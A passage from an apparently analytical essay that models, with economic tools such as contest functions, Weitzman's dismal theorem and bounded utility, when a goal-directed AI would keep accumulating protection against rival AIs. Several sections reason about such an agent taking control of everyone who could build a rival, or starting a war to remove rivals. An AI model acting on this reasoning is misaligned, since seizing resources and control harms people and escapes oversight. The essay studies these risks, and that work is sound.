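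Some of Gordon and Loeb's other assumptions are harder to apply to rival AIs. Their firm is risk-neutral about money, and they excluded catastrophic losses because they thought risk neutrality was unrealistic for such losses. This is less of a problem for an expected-utility agent, since L already measures how bad the catastrophe is in utility. But the basic model assumes that each unit of protection reduces the agent's utility by the same amount, which is false if the agent runs out of other uses for its wealth. Gordon and Loeb also assumed that security has no fixed costs. A firm that must pay a large sum before it gets any protection may spend more than 37% of its expected loss, or buy nothing.

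The firm in their model also cannot affect how often anyone attacks it. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (Ebel and Mitra, 2022) lets the attacker respond to the firm's defenses. The attacker can make as many attempts as it likes, each at a cost, and stops when another isn't worth making. If its prize is 10 and each attempt costs 1, it won't attack at all if an attempt has less than about a 9.5% chance of success. Suppose the defender also has 10 to lose and an attempt on its undefended system would succeed 75% of the time. Using Gordon and Loeb's power-law formula with α and β both at 1, the defender would spend 1.7 if it expected a single attempt. Against an attacker that can keep trying, it does best to spend 6.9, which is just enough to deter every attack.

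Deterrence gives the agent a point at which to stop buying protection, even though its defences could still fail. The amount of protection needed to deter an attacker depends on the attacker's costs. If attempts were a thousand times cheaper, the defender in this example would have to spend about 7,500 to deter them, though it has only 10 to lose.

### When strength only shifts the odds

The basic model assumes that protection of x always stops a weaker rival and never stops a stronger one. Real conflicts are less predictable. Economists describe them with contest functions, which give each side's chance of winning as a function of the effort that both sides put in. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, compared two kinds. In the ratio form, an agent with protection x facing a rival of strength s loses with probability

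s^m / (x^m + s^m),

where m determines how decisive an advantage is. With m = 1, an agent twice as strong as its rival loses a third of the time. In the difference form, the probability of losing is 1/(1 + e^(k(x − s))), so it depends on how many units separate the two sides. As m grows towards infinity, the ratio form turns into the rule of the basic model, in which the stronger side always wins.

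The choice of contest function can matter as much as the tail. Suppose the agent knows it will face exactly one rival, of strength 100, with L again equal to 1,000,000 and c equal to 1.

| How strength decides the contest | Protection bought | Chance of losing |
|---|---|---|
| The stronger side always wins | just over 100 | 0 |
| Difference form, k = 0.04 | 365 | 0.0025% |
| Ratio form, m = 2 | 2,700 | 0.14% |
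| Ratio form, m = 1 | 9,900 | 1% |

With m = 1 the agent buys 99 times its rival's strength, even though it knows exactly how strong the rival is. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya show in *Contest Functions* that the ratio form follows if each side's performance is its effort multiplied by random luck, and luck has an inverse exponential distribution. Despite the name, the upper tail of this distribution is a power law with exponent m. So the agent in the last row is guarding against a weak rival with extraordinary luck, which is about as hard as guarding against an extraordinarily strong one.

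When the rival's strength and its luck both have power-law tails, the lower exponent largely determines how much the agent buys. If strength has an exponent of 2 and luck has an exponent of 1, the agent buys about 1,400 units, compared with 126 when the stronger side always wins. If strength has an exponent of 0.5 and luck has an exponent of 1, the agent buys about 8,400 units, compared with 6,300 when the stronger side always wins. Demand is finite in every case because the agent can lose at most L.

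Hirshleifer thought that the ratio form suits battles on open ground with full information, and the difference form suits conflicts in which the weaker side can hide or the winner gets tired. The choice of form also affects whether anyone arms at all. Under the ratio form, two sides cannot both stay unarmed, because the first to make even a tiny effort goes from a 50% chance of winning to certainty. Under the difference form, a tiny effort brings only a tiny advantage. With k at 0.04 and a prize worth 100 to each side, neither gains by arming if the other does not. If the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other, the side that values it more spends 66 and the other spends nothing but has a 6.7% chance of winning. No one knows whether either form would describe a conflict between superintelligent AIs well, or which would do so better.

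### Protection that costs nothing

So far, the cost of a unit of protection, c, has been above zero. As c falls towards zero, the agent's demand for protection grows without limit under every kind of tail. L is again 1,000,000.

| Cost of one unit | Exponential tail | a = 2 | a = 1 | a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 126 | 1,000 | 6,300 |
| 1 thousandth | 21 | 1,260 | 31,600 | 630,000 |
| 1 millionth | 28 | 12,600 | 1 million | 63 million |

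If the unit cost c is exactly zero, the agent never has a reason to stop buying under either an exponential or a heavy tail, because one more unit always does some good, however little. When c is positive, the tail has a large effect on demand. If c falls by a factor of a million, demand only doubles under the exponential tail, but it grows ten-thousandfold under the heavy tail with a = 0.5. The agent's total spending falls even as it buys more. With a = 0.5, it spends 6,300 when each unit costs 1, and 63 when it buys 63 million units at a millionth each.

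Bostrom's example of the 32 paperclips works the same way without any rivals. An AI that wants to make 32 paperclips has made them, but it can't be completely sure that it counted correctly or that every paperclip meets the specifications, so it uses some extra resources to check again and again. Bostrom makes the same point in a later book, *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's summary of part of that book, illustrates it with an AI that wants only ten paperclips. For this AI, trying to become more certain that it has them is always worth more than doing nothing.

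Suppose the AI values having 32 good paperclips at 1,000, the chance of a mistake starts at 1%, and each round of tests removes nine tenths of the remaining chance. The first round is worth 9, the second 0.9 and the tenth nine billionths. The returns diminish steeply and the risk has a thin tail, but the AI never stops testing if testing uses up nothing it values. If each round used up something it valued at 0.01, it would stop after three, because the fourth is worth only 0.009.

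Bostrom himself says the AI keeps testing only "so long as there were no alternative action with a higher expected utility". Gallow points out that we can conclude little from cases where an agent gives up nothing to get something. Power is worth having on those terms, but so are birthday candles, and no one expects superintelligent AIs to stockpile birthday candles.

### Three sources of cost

An agent with more than one goal can usually do something else with its resources. If the paperclip AI also wants to calculate digits of pi, it can't use the computers that are recounting paperclips to do so. The second goal gives c a positive value, and any constant positive value makes demand finite. But finite demand can still be enormous. If the agent values the alternative use of a unit at only a billionth, with L at 1,000,000, it stops at 35 units of protection under the exponential tail, at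 32 million with a = 1 and at 6.3 billion with a = 0.5. Almost any competing goal is therefore enough to keep demand modest under a thin tail, but the agent has to care a good deal more about its other goals for this to happen under a heavy one.

A deadline can also make further accumulation pointless. Gallow's AI has the goal of delivering a quart of milk as soon as possible, but once it has done so, its goal doesn't rule out spending the rest of time checking that the delivery happened. An AI whose goal is to deliver the milk within the next ten minutes has no such use for resources after that, because it has already succeeded or failed and can no longer correct a mistake. *Superintelligence 12* also mentions that short time horizons and goals that take little to achieve can make long-term investment in infrastructure less attractive.

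A deadline helps a defending agent in two ways. First, an agent that needs to hold its planet for one century instead of a hundred may face only a hundredth as many rivals. With a = 1 and the same cost per unit, it then buys about a tenth as much protection. Second, the deadline limits what the agent can collect in time. Even at the speed of light, it could bring nothing back within a century from more than 50 light years away. Within those limits, it would still take all the free protection it could get. A deadline doesn't help an agent that wants its planet to be safe forever.

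Adding protection may also endanger what it is meant to protect. An AI that takes over the Earth to recount its paperclips might provoke people into destroying it, or cause an accident that ruins the paperclips. After a few rounds of checking, either outcome is probably more likely than a miscount. This reply applies even to an agent with only one goal and no deadline, because it doesn't depend on the agent having another use for the resources.

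Suppose each extra unit of protection carries a probability h of losing everything. The cost of a unit is then h times L, and the best level of protection is

x* = (a/h)^(1/(1+a)).

The formula no longer contains L, because higher stakes raise the expected losses from rivals and from accumulation in the same proportion. If h is one in a billion, the agent stops at 21 units under the exponential tail, at about 31,600 with a = 1 and at 630,000 with a = 0.5. These figures are the same whether it stands to lose a thousand units of utility or a trillion.

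The strength of this reply depends on how the danger changes as the agent grows. A constant danger per unit is probably too pessimistic for an agent that expands by copying itself, since a large expansion need not be much riskier than a small one. If every doubling of its protection carries a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, the agent stops adding protection at around 700,000 with a = 1 and at around 120 billion with a = 0.5. Resistance from humans would stop being a danger once the agent was strong enough to ignore it, but other dangers could persist. Bostrom notes that even a singleton might avoid developing certain technologies if it is unsure of its own stability, because they could help to bring it down or make its collapse more harmful. An agent that fills the galaxy with copies of itself also has to trust every copy.

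### How quickly the cost has to fall

Bostrom expected the cost of acquiring resources to keep declining. An AI would go on adding defences indefinitely only if the cost of each doubling of protection fell at least as fast as its value to the AI. With a = 1, each doubling is worth half as much as the one before. With a = 0.5 it is worth 71% as much, and with a = 2 it is worth a quarter as much.

Since the agent will never pay more than L in total, it can keep buying forever only if an unlimited amount of protection has a limited total cost. Familiar kinds of price decline don't come close to meeting this condition. If a unit of protection becomes 20% cheaper every time the agent doubles its total, each doubling still costs 60% more than the last, because it requires twice as many units. With a = 1 and the first unit costing 1, the agent stops at about 3,800 units, compared with 1,000 if the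 price stayed constant.

A self-copying probe might meet that condition, because the agent only has to spend resources on one launch and the copies carry out the rest of the expansion. The tail then affects whether the launch is worthwhile. An agent that already has the protection shown in the first table would spend at most 1 on a launch under the exponential tail, even if the launch would make it completely safe, but up to 12,600 with a = 0.5. After the launch, diminishing returns make each new layer of defence worth less than the last. They cannot end the expansion, though, if there is no better use for the matter, no deadline and no danger in expanding, because the agent would save nothing by stopping.

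## When does the demand for protection have no limit?

An agent that can lose only its planet never spends more on protection than the planet is worth to it. If stronger rivals do more harm than weaker ones, there may be no such limit. Economists have debated a similar problem in climate policy, where Weitzman's dismal theorem seems to justify giving up almost everything for safety.

### The dismal theorem

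Weitzman assumed that society gets a utility of C^(1−r)/(1−r) from consumption C, where r is the coefficient of relative risk aversion. Because r is the same at every level of consumption, economists call this a constant relative risk aversion (CRRA) utility function. Marginal utility, the value of a little extra consumption, is C^(−r).

With r = 2, which Weitzman considered plausible, utility is −1/C. If consumption falls to a hundredth of today's level, utility falls from −1 to −100, and a little extra consumption becomes 10,000 times as valuable. As consumption approaches zero, utility falls and marginal utility rises, both without limit.

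Nobody knows how far consumption could fall. People have to estimate the spread of its logarithm from limited data, which gives the logarithm a power-law tail. With four observations, a fall to a 485-millionth of today's consumption is only about 16 times less likely than a fall to a 22,000th, because it is only twice as large on a logarithmic scale. But the larger fall makes extra consumption 485 million times as valuable as the smaller one does. Marginal utility grows so much faster than probability shrinks that expected marginal utility is infinite for any r above zero and any finite number of observations. Taken literally, this means people should pay any price today for the first guaranteed bit of extra consumption in the future.

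To get a finite answer, Weitzman added a floor, a level of consumption at which society would not survive. He derived it from the value of a statistical life, the rate at which people trade consumption against a small risk of death. The floor is about 1% of current consumption if that value is 100 times current consumption, and about 0.1% if it is 1,000 times. The dismal theorem is that expected marginal utility grows without limit as this value does. The relevant value for climate policy is that of a whole civilisation, which is presumably larger than that of one person, but no one knows by how much.

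The answer depends heavily on that value. Weitzman calculated that if civilisation is worth 1,000 times current consumption and has a 0.5% chance of ending, people should be willing to give up 83% of their consumption to remove the danger. The same formula gives 33% if civilisation is worth 100 times current consumption, and 98% if it is worth 10,000 times. Newbold and Daigneault, whose results Conte and Kelly report, found a similar pattern. If consumption is assumed never to fall below 0.5% of its current level, it is worth giving up 10% of consumption every year to prevent all warming. If the floor is a ten-millionth of the current level, it is worth giving up 99%.

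### What the critics said

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, objected to the CRRA utility function. Suppose an asteroid might destroy all consumption on Earth, and deflecting it would cost $10 trillion. If r is above 1, this function implies that society should pay even if the chance of a collision is only 10^−20, or 10^−1,000,000. Nordhaus thought this unrealistic, because real societies tolerate a tiny chance of ruin when removing it is extremely expensive.

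Nordhaus also doubted that the tail is heavy enough for the theorem to apply. Suppose the chance that consumption falls below a fraction C of its current level shrinks as C^a. Expected marginal utility is then infinite only if risk aversion, r, is at least a. Nordhaus estimated a at between 2.3 and 4.5 from economic disasters of the past century, and concluded that people are not normally risk-averse enough to meet this condition. But his lowest estimate is not far above Weitzman's r = 2, and it comes from only 30 disasters.

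Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, replied that the infinity was "a side show". He agreed that no one would really pay without limit, but repeated his earlier point that any finite answer depends on details no one knows. As an example, he valued a statistical life at $10 million, or 200 years of average American income, and took a 1 in 20 chance of at least 10°C of warming, which he assumed for the sake of argument would kill all of humanity. Each person should then be willing to pay about ten years' income to avoid it. Weitzman admitted this figure was easy to criticise, but he thought it showed how hard it is to find an upper limit.

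Pindyck (2012), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, argued that unlimited marginal utility makes little sense. Once marginal utility has a limit, its expected value is finite even under a heavy tail, and a thin tail can justify more spending than a heavy one. Two distributions from Weitzman's reply, both fitted to the same estimates of moderate warming, show how. If greenhouse gases reach 700 parts per million, the thin-tailed distribution gives a 29% chance of at least 5°C of warming and a 0.1% chance of at least 10°C. The heavy-tailed one gives 25% and 3.2%. Suppose that warming below 5°C does no harm, that all warming from 5°C to 10°C is equally harmful, and that warming of 10°C or more is twice as bad. The expected loss is then higher under the thin tail, because it makes the lesser disaster more likely. The heavy tail gives a higher expected loss only if warming of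 10°C or more is over about 2.3 times as bad.

Horowitz and Lange, and separately Larry Karp, pointed out that society need not spend everything on safety even if the first unit is infinitely valuable. Millner (2013) proves this in general in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*. For example, suppose that r = 2 and that consumption is 1 today and will be 1 in the future, except for a one-in-a-million chance that it will be zero. Without savings, society's expected utility is minus infinity, so the first unit it saves is infinitely valuable. But once it has saved something, it can no longer end up with nothing. If it cares equally about the present and the future, it should save only 0.6% of today's consumption.

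This reply assumes that savings survive the catastrophe. As Conte and Kelly explain, Horowitz and Lange later showed that the less likely savings are to survive in the worst cases, the more society should set aside, until it sets aside everything. Millner doubts that any climate policy is certain to deliver consumption to the future, and an agent with rivals can't buy defences that are certain to work either. But the cases differ because defences that fail completely against the strongest rivals do nothing to reduce the worst losses, which gives the agent less reason to buy them.

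### When stronger rivals do more harm

Weitzman listed runaway computer systems among half a dozen other catastrophes to which his theorem might apply, though he thought climate change more worrying. To apply his reasoning to AI rivals, suppose a rival of strength s that gets past the agent's defences causes a loss of L·s^b. L is now the loss caused by the weakest possible rival, whose strength is 1, and b measures how quickly losses grow with strength. If b = 1, a rival twice as strong does twice as much harm, and if b = 0, every rival does the same harm, as in the basic model.

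Under a power-law tail with exponent a, the marginal value of protection at x is the loss to a rival of strength x times the probability density there:

L·x^b × a·x^(−a−1) = aL·x^(b−a−1).

As long as b is below a + 1, this falls as x grows, and the agent stops when it drops to the unit cost c:

x* = (aL/c)^(1/(1+a−b)).

Each time the agent doubles its protection, the rivals it newly stops are 2^a times less likely than those the previous doubling stopped, but each would do 2^b times as much harm. Each doubling is therefore worth 2^(b−a) times as much as the one before and, if the unit cost is constant, costs twice as much.

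If b is below a, each doubling is worth less than the one before. The values of all future doublings add up to a finite total, so both the expected loss and the demand for protection are finite.

If b is at least a but below a + 1, each doubling is worth at least as much as the last, so their values add up to infinity. The expected loss is infinite at every level of protection. But the cost of a doubling grows faster than its value, so the agent should still stop at some point.

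If b is greater than a + 1, the value of each doubling grows faster than its cost, so the agent never has a reason to stop.

The table shows what this means for a = 1, with L at 1,000,000 and c at 1.

| b | Protection bought | Expected loss that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| 1 | 1 million | infinite |
| 1.5 | 1 trillion | infinite |
| 2 or more | no limit | infinite |

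Under the exponential tail e^(−x), demand is finite for every b. With b = 3, the agent buys 23 units, compared with 14 when b = 0. But losses could grow faster than any power of s. If each extra unit of strength made a rival 2.7 times less likely but three times as harmful, demand would have no limit under the exponential tail either. So a heavy tail is neither necessary nor sufficient for unlimited demand. Weitzman described this in his reply as a race in the tail between how fast probabilities fall and how fast damages rise.

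### How to compare infinite losses

When b lies between a and a + 1, the expected loss is infinite whatever the agent does, so the agent can't use ordinary expected utility theory to find the best level of protection. It can still choose by comparing its options separately for each possible rival before averaging.

Suppose that a = 1 and b = 1, and the agent is deciding whether to increase its protection from 1 million to 2 million. The increase matters only against rivals with strengths between those two levels, because weaker rivals would fail anyway and stronger ones would win anyway and do the same harm. The extra million units save the agent 693,000 on average but cost 1 million. Going from 500,000 to 1 million also saves 693,000 on average but costs only 500,000. The agent should therefore buy the first million units but not the second.

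The philosopher Mark Colyvan's relative expectation theory compares options in this way. Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, goes further and gives infinite expectations definite sizes. In ordinary mathematics, 1 + 1 + 1 + … and 2 + 2 + 2 + … both add up to infinity, so they are equal. Ord uses the hyperreal numbers, which include many infinite numbers, and replaces the infinite upper limit of a sum or integral with one particular infinite number, ω. The first sum is then ω and the second is 2ω. A St. Petersburg game that pays in units of utility is worth about log₂ ω, and a half-chance of playing it is worth half as much.

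For the agent with a = 1 and b = 1, this method gives an expected loss of L × (ln ω − ln x) at protection x. The infinite part, L × ln ω, is the same at every level of protection, so it cancels when the agent compares two levels, leaving the same finite difference as before. Ord acknowledges that a simpler method, which economists call the overtaking criterion, gives the same ranking. To apply it here, the agent ignores all rivals beyond some cutoff, compares the options, and checks which one stays ahead as the cutoff rises.

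The value of some sums, such as 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 and so on, depends on an arbitrary choice in how one constructs the hyperreals. A more serious difficulty for the agent is that an infinite expected loss is worse than any certain finite loss. With protection of 1 million and a = 1, the agent has only a one-in-a-million chance of meeting a rival that can defeat it. Yet it should accept a certain loss of 10^100 to be free of all rivals, even though any loss a rival inflicts will be finite and probably much smaller. Ord discusses the mirror image of this problem, in which someone gives up a sure infinite gain for a gamble that can only yield a finite one. His best guess is that we have to abandon the principle that a gamble can't be worth more than every one of its possible outcomes.

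When b is between a and a + 1, the agent's demand for stronger defences is finite, but there is no limit to what it would give up for something that makes every rival less likely. A treaty that reduced the chance of each possible rival by 1%, however strong the rival, would remove 1% of an infinite loss. By the same reasoning, the agent would run almost any risk for a small chance of ensuring that no rival ever arises. It might stop strengthening its defences and still try to take control of everyone who could build a rival AI.

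Nordhaus described the opposite case, in which the expected harm from asteroids is infinite but no policy can stop the worst ones. Those asteroids then have no effect on which policy is best. So whether an infinite expected loss should affect the agent's behaviour depends on whether the agent can do anything about the strongest rivals.

A physical limit M on the strength of rivals makes all these amounts finite. With a = 1 and b = 1, the agent buys 1 million units of protection whether M is 10^20 or 10^30. It would pay about 320,000 for the treaty with the lower limit and 550,000 with the higher one. With b = 1.5, it buys a trillion units under either limit, but the treaty is worth 200 trillion with the lower limit and 20 quintillion with the higher one. M therefore barely affects the demand for defences but can enormously change the demand for prevention, so Weitzman's warning about unknowable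 details applies mainly to prevention.

Policies can also make the tail lighter. In Millner's model, spending on climate policy makes extreme temperatures less likely by raising the tail exponent. The expected loss is finite only if a exceeds b, so society should spend at least enough to raise a above b. If no amount of spending is enough, it should spend everything. Millner estimates that, for a common model of climate damage and a tail with a = 1, the expected loss is infinite if r is 1.5 or more. Under a steeper damage function that Weitzman preferred, an r of about 1.15 is enough.

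AI rivals might offer a similar opportunity. If a rival's growth stops at a random time, the tail exponent is the yearly chance of stopping divided by the growth rate. A treaty that doubled that chance would double the exponent, for example from 0.36 to 0.72. With b = 0.5, that increase would make an infinite expected loss finite, which no amount of ordinary protection could do.

### When each unit is worth more than the last

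When b = a + 1, every unit of protection is worth aL. An agent with a = 1 and L = 1,000,000 would buy unlimited protection at a price of 999,999 per unit but none at 1,000,001.

Above that boundary, no fixed price is high enough to limit demand. Suppose L = 1, a = 1, b = 3 and each unit of protection costs 1,000. An extra unit at protection level x is worth x, so each of the first thousand units costs more than it is worth. But buying more than about 2,000 units is better than buying none, and buying still more is always better. An agent with limited resources would put all of them into protection, regardless of their other uses.

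If an agent's resources can keep growing, no level of protection is best. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives a similar example for AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideal agent. In the example, the agent should eventually take a certain action, but it always does better to wait one more step. No policy is optimal, and an agent that follows this reasoning at every step never acts. Similarly, an agent that plans to use its resources for something else once it is safe enough might never start.

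If there is a physical limit M, the agent stops there. With a = 1 and b = 3, it would buy 10^20 units if it believed that M was 10^20, and 10^30 if it believed that M was 10^30. Nordhaus illustrates this sensitivity with earthquakes. Planners who prepare for the worst earthquake in a century might forbid building within 100 metres of a fault. Planning for rarer earthquakes usually makes little difference. But if the harm grows fast enough, the recommended distance rises to 200 metres, then 400, then 1,000, and keeps rising as planners consider rarer earthquakes.

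### What could make losses grow with strength?

A stronger rival can do more harm only if the agent has more to lose. An agent that cares only about its planet, or only about its own survival, has b = 0, so its demand for protection is finite however heavy the tail is, as long as protection has a constant positive cost.

Losses might grow with a rival's strength if the agent wants as much of the universe as it can get. If physics and technology allow a rival to control vast resources, they probably allow the agent to do so too. The agent then has the most to lose in the possible worlds where its rivals are strongest. If strength is proportional to the resources one can control, and the agent values every unit of resources equally, b is 1. If the agent's utility grows only with the logarithm of its resources, b is effectively zero.

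Some outcomes may also be worse than destruction. An AI that wants paperclips can't end up with fewer than none, but for an AI that wants to prevent suffering, a rival filling its territory with suffering beings could be much worse than being destroyed. The harm might be proportional to the rival's resources, which again gives b = 1. If a rival twice as strong could also cause this harm for twice as long, b would be 2, and demand would have no limit for any a below 1.

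Losses proportional to strength (b = 1) can't create unlimited demand at a constant unit cost. Under a power-law tail, that would require a to be below zero, which is impossible. Demand is also limited under tails heavier than any power law, as long as the probability density falls steadily. The chance that the strongest rival lies between x/2 and x is then at least x/2 times the density at x. This chance must shrink to zero as x grows, so x times the density must too. When b = 1, the marginal value of protection is L times that product, so it eventually falls below any constant unit cost.

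A falling price can change that conclusion. If protection becomes 20% cheaper each time the agent doubles its total, each doubling costs 1.6 times as much as the last. For a rival that doubles in strength every year and keeps growing for four years on average, the exponent a is 0.36. With b = 1, each doubling of protection is then worth 1.56 times as much as the last, so the agent eventually stops buying. If rivals grow twice as fast, a falls to 0.18, each doubling of protection is worth 1.77 times as much as the last, and the agent never stops.

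Harm might depend on a rival's capability rather than its strength in conflict. In the earlier example, strength is the fourth root of capability, so a tail exponent of 0.5 for capability becomes 2 for strength, which means a thinner tail. But if harm is proportional to capability, it grows as the fourth power of strength, so b is 4. That is above a + 1, so demand has no limit. Because capability brings so little advantage in conflict, modest defences can stop enormously capable rivals, which makes further defences more worthwhile. If b were 0, the same diminishing returns to capability would reduce the agent's demand.

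An agent acting for many people can face unlimited losses even if each person's utility has a floor, because, as Millner shows, the total or average of their utilities can still fall without limit. For example, suppose that in a catastrophe half of all people lose 4 units of utility, a quarter lose 16, an eighth lose 64, and so on. These groups add 2, 4, 8 and so on to the average loss, which therefore has no limit. This requires an infinite population. Among a billion people the average loss is finite, at about 2 billion units, but the most vulnerable person accounts for half of it. An AI that added up everyone's utilities would then base its demand for protection largely on one person's potential loss.

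### Agents that consider every computable possibility

The results so far assume a particular tail and a particular rate at which losses grow. For an agent with a very wide range of hypotheses, expected utilities do not converge under any computable utility function that is unbounded. *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc, 2007) proves this for an agent that gives some probability to every environment that a computer program could describe and that fits what the agent has observed so far.

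The proof uses the fact that short programs can output extremely large numbers. Let B(n) be the largest number output by any of the first n programs in some list that eventually stop. For any computable function, B(n) exceeds it for infinitely many n. For each of these programs, there is a hypothesis in which the environment gives the agent at least as much utility as the number the program outputs. The hypothesis is hardly more complicated than the program, so its probability has a computable lower bound. Infinitely many hypotheses therefore offer enough utility to outweigh their low probability. Each adds at least 1 to the sum, so the sum doesn't converge.

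A later version, *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009), extended this to agents that interact repeatedly with their environment. If utility has no upper limit, the expected utility of any policy is undefined or infinite. If utility has no lower limit, the expected utility is undefined or minus infinity, and if utility has neither limit, the expected utility is undefined.

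For an agent with rivals, this means that the expected loss can be infinite even if losses grow only as fast as the logarithm of strength, or the logarithm of that logarithm, rather than as a power of strength. Comparing options under each hypothesis and adding up the differences doesn't help either. In some of the agent's hypotheses one more unit of protection brings an enormous gain, in others it brings an enormous loss, and the sum of the differences is undefined. De Blanc's theorem therefore shows that expected utility gives the agent no reason to prefer any amount of protection over any other, not that the agent would want unlimited protection.

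De Blanc suggests changing one of the theorem's assumptions. The theorem might not apply if the agent's utility depended on something other than what it perceives, if the utility function were uncomputable, or if the agent considered fewer hypotheses. A prior that shrinks as the stakes grow would also break the proof. De Blanc thinks the simplest solution may be to bound the utility function.

Ord considers it rash to impose a bound just to get rid of infinities, because the bound also changes how an agent chooses when everything is finite. For example, the agent could no longer hold that creating a happy life is equally good no matter how many others exist.

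## Does bounded utility cap the demand, or raise it?

Bounding the agent's utility on both sides, as de Blanc suggested, removes the infinite expectations. But under some bounded utility functions, the agent still spends nearly everything it has on protection, although it would take hardly any risk to get more.

### What a floor and a ceiling achieve

If an agent's utility has both a floor and a ceiling, its expected loss is finite under any tail, as it is for the agent that can lose only its planet. The sums in de Blanc's theorem also converge, because each hypothesis adds at most a fixed amount times its probability.

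An agent that wants as much of the universe as possible needs a ceiling on its utility to keep its expected loss finite, because the ceiling limits how much it could have had. An agent that wants to prevent suffering needs a floor instead, which limits how bad things can get.

Suppose a rival of strength s does s³ units of harm, the tail exponent a is 1, and each unit of protection costs 1. Losses grow so fast that the agent never has a reason to stop buying protection. Now suppose bounds on its utility limit the loss to a million. All rivals stronger than 100 do the same harm, so the marginal value of protection beyond 100 units is 1,000,000/x², where x is the number of units bought. The agent stops at 1,000 units, exactly as it would if even the weakest rival did a million units of harm. If the bounds allowed a loss of 100 million, it would buy 10,000 units.

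### Why a ceiling alone is not enough

The utility function 1 − e^(−rw), where w is wealth, has constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), which means the agent's attitude to a gamble of a given size doesn't depend on how much it already has. If wealth can't fall below zero, utility has a floor of 0 as well as a ceiling of 1. But a debt would put w below zero, and so might a rival that filled the agent's territory with whatever the agent most wants to prevent.

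Suppose that defeat leaves the agent with wealth of −s, where s has a power-law tail. The expected utility of defeat is then 1 minus the average of e^(rs), which is

∫ e^(rs) · a·s^(−a−1) ds, from s = 1 to infinity.

An exponential grows faster than any power, so this integral is infinite and the expected utility is minus infinity for every tail exponent and every positive r. With r = 0.01 and a very light power law, a = 10, the probability of a shortfall above 1,000 is 1 in 10^30. A shortfall of about that size lowers utility by about 22,000 units, so it adds almost nothing to the expected loss. A shortfall above 10,000 is ten billion times less likely, but it lowers utility by at least 10^43 units and dominates the expected loss.

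A CARA agent's expected loss can be infinite even under an exponential tail, for example if a shortfall becomes only ten times less likely with each additional 1,000 units. The CRRA functions that Weitzman used aren't bounded on both sides either. They have a ceiling but no floor when r is above 1, a floor but no ceiling when r is below 1, and neither when r equals 1 (the logarithm).

An agent that is risk-averse at every level of wealth, including negative levels, cannot have a floor on its utility. Risk aversion means that each unit lost hurts more than the one before, so the harm adds up without limit. A floor makes the expected loss finite, but it requires that, far enough down, each further unit lost hurts less than the one before. In that region the agent prefers a gamble to a certain outcome with the same expected value. If its utility is almost flat below a debt of 1,000, and it already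 owes 1,000, it will take nearly any bet that might get it out of debt.

### How a ceiling can raise spending on protection

In most of the models so far, the agent gives up a fixed amount of utility for each unit of protection. But an agent close to its maximum utility would gain almost nothing from other uses of its resources, so it gives up very little by using them for protection.

Suppose the agent has wealth W. It spends x on protection, at a price of 1 per unit, and uses the rest for its goal. If a rival stronger than x appears, the agent loses everything and its utility is zero. With a = 1 it survives with probability 1 − 1/x. If its utility is linear, it maximises

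(1 − 1/x)(W − x) = W + 1 − x − W/x.

The derivative, −1 + W/x², is zero when x is the square root of W. With wealth of 10,000, the agent spends 100, or 1% of its wealth, on protection and has a 99% chance of surviving.

With CARA utility it maximises

(1 − 1/x)(1 − e^(−ry)),

where y = W − x is the amount it uses for its goal. Moving one more unit from the goal to protection gains (1/x²)(1 − e^(−ry)) through better odds of survival and loses (1 − 1/x)·r·e^(−ry) through a smaller achievement. The agent stops where these are equal, which gives

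e^(ry) = 1 + r·x(x − 1).

For r = 0.01 and W = 10,000, the solution is x = 8,648 and y = 1,352, so the agent spends 86% of its wealth on protection. If it bought only 100 units of protection, as the linear agent does, the last unit it used for its goal would add about 10^−45 to its utility, while another unit of protection would add about 10^−4. At W = 100,000, it uses 1,838 units for its goal, only 486 more than before, and spends the other 98% of its wealth on protection.

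A ceiling doesn't always have such a strong effect. The table shows the share of wealth that agents with four different utility functions spend on protection when a = 1.

| Utility of using y units | Ceiling | Share at W = 10,000 | Share at W = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| y | none | 1% | 0.3% |
| ln(1 + y/100) | none | 2% | 0.8% |
| y/(y + 100) | 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 1 − e^(−0.01y) | 1 | 86% | 98% |

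The result depends on how quickly utility levels off compared with how quickly protection reduces the risk. Under the third function, utility falls short of its ceiling by about 100/y, and the residual risk is 1/x. Both shrink at the same rate, so the agent divides its wealth in a fixed proportion. Under CARA, the shortfall shrinks exponentially, so spending more on the goal soon adds almost nothing, while the risk is still worth reducing. Under CRRA, as wealth grows, the share spent on protection rises towards 100% if r is above a + 1 and falls towards zero if r is below it.

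The agent spends nearly everything on protection only if the tail is heavy and its utility function levels off quickly. The CARA agent with wealth of 10,000 spends 90% of it on protection when a = 0.5 and 78% when a = 2. But if the residual risk is e^(−x), an exponential tail, it spends only about 1%, and the share is still about 1% at wealth of 100,000. Under that tail, more protection stops being useful long before other spending does.

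If utility levels off at a higher wealth, the effect still appears, but at higher wealth. With r at 0.00001 instead of 0.01, the CARA agent behaves almost like the linear one at wealth of 10,000 and spends about 1% on protection, but at wealth of 10 million it spends 80%.

### Why the same agent would risk so little

Increasing protection from 1% to 86% of its wealth raises the agent's chance of survival only from 99% to 99.988%. The agent still chooses to spend the 86%, because the wealth it gives up is worth almost nothing to it. For the same reason, it would accept very little risk to get more wealth.

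Suppose an agent with wealth of 10,000 could start a war that would multiply its wealth by ten if it won and destroy it if it lost. The linear agent would fight even with a 90% chance of defeat, because victory would raise its expected utility from 9,801 to about 99,400. The CARA agent would fight only if the chance of defeat were below about 1 in 9,400. Even if victory brought unlimited wealth and complete safety, it would not accept a chance of defeat above about 1 in 8,500.

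How much an agent spends on defence is therefore a poor guide to how much it would gamble. The agent that spends 1% is far more likely to start a war than the other.

The CARA agent's caution also depends on its already being safe. If it had a 30% chance of losing everything however much it spent on defence, it would accept almost a 30% chance of destruction in a single gamble that would remove all rivals if it succeeded. A ceiling on utility reduces the value of extra wealth, but not the value of surviving rather than being destroyed.

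### Safety spending in richer societies

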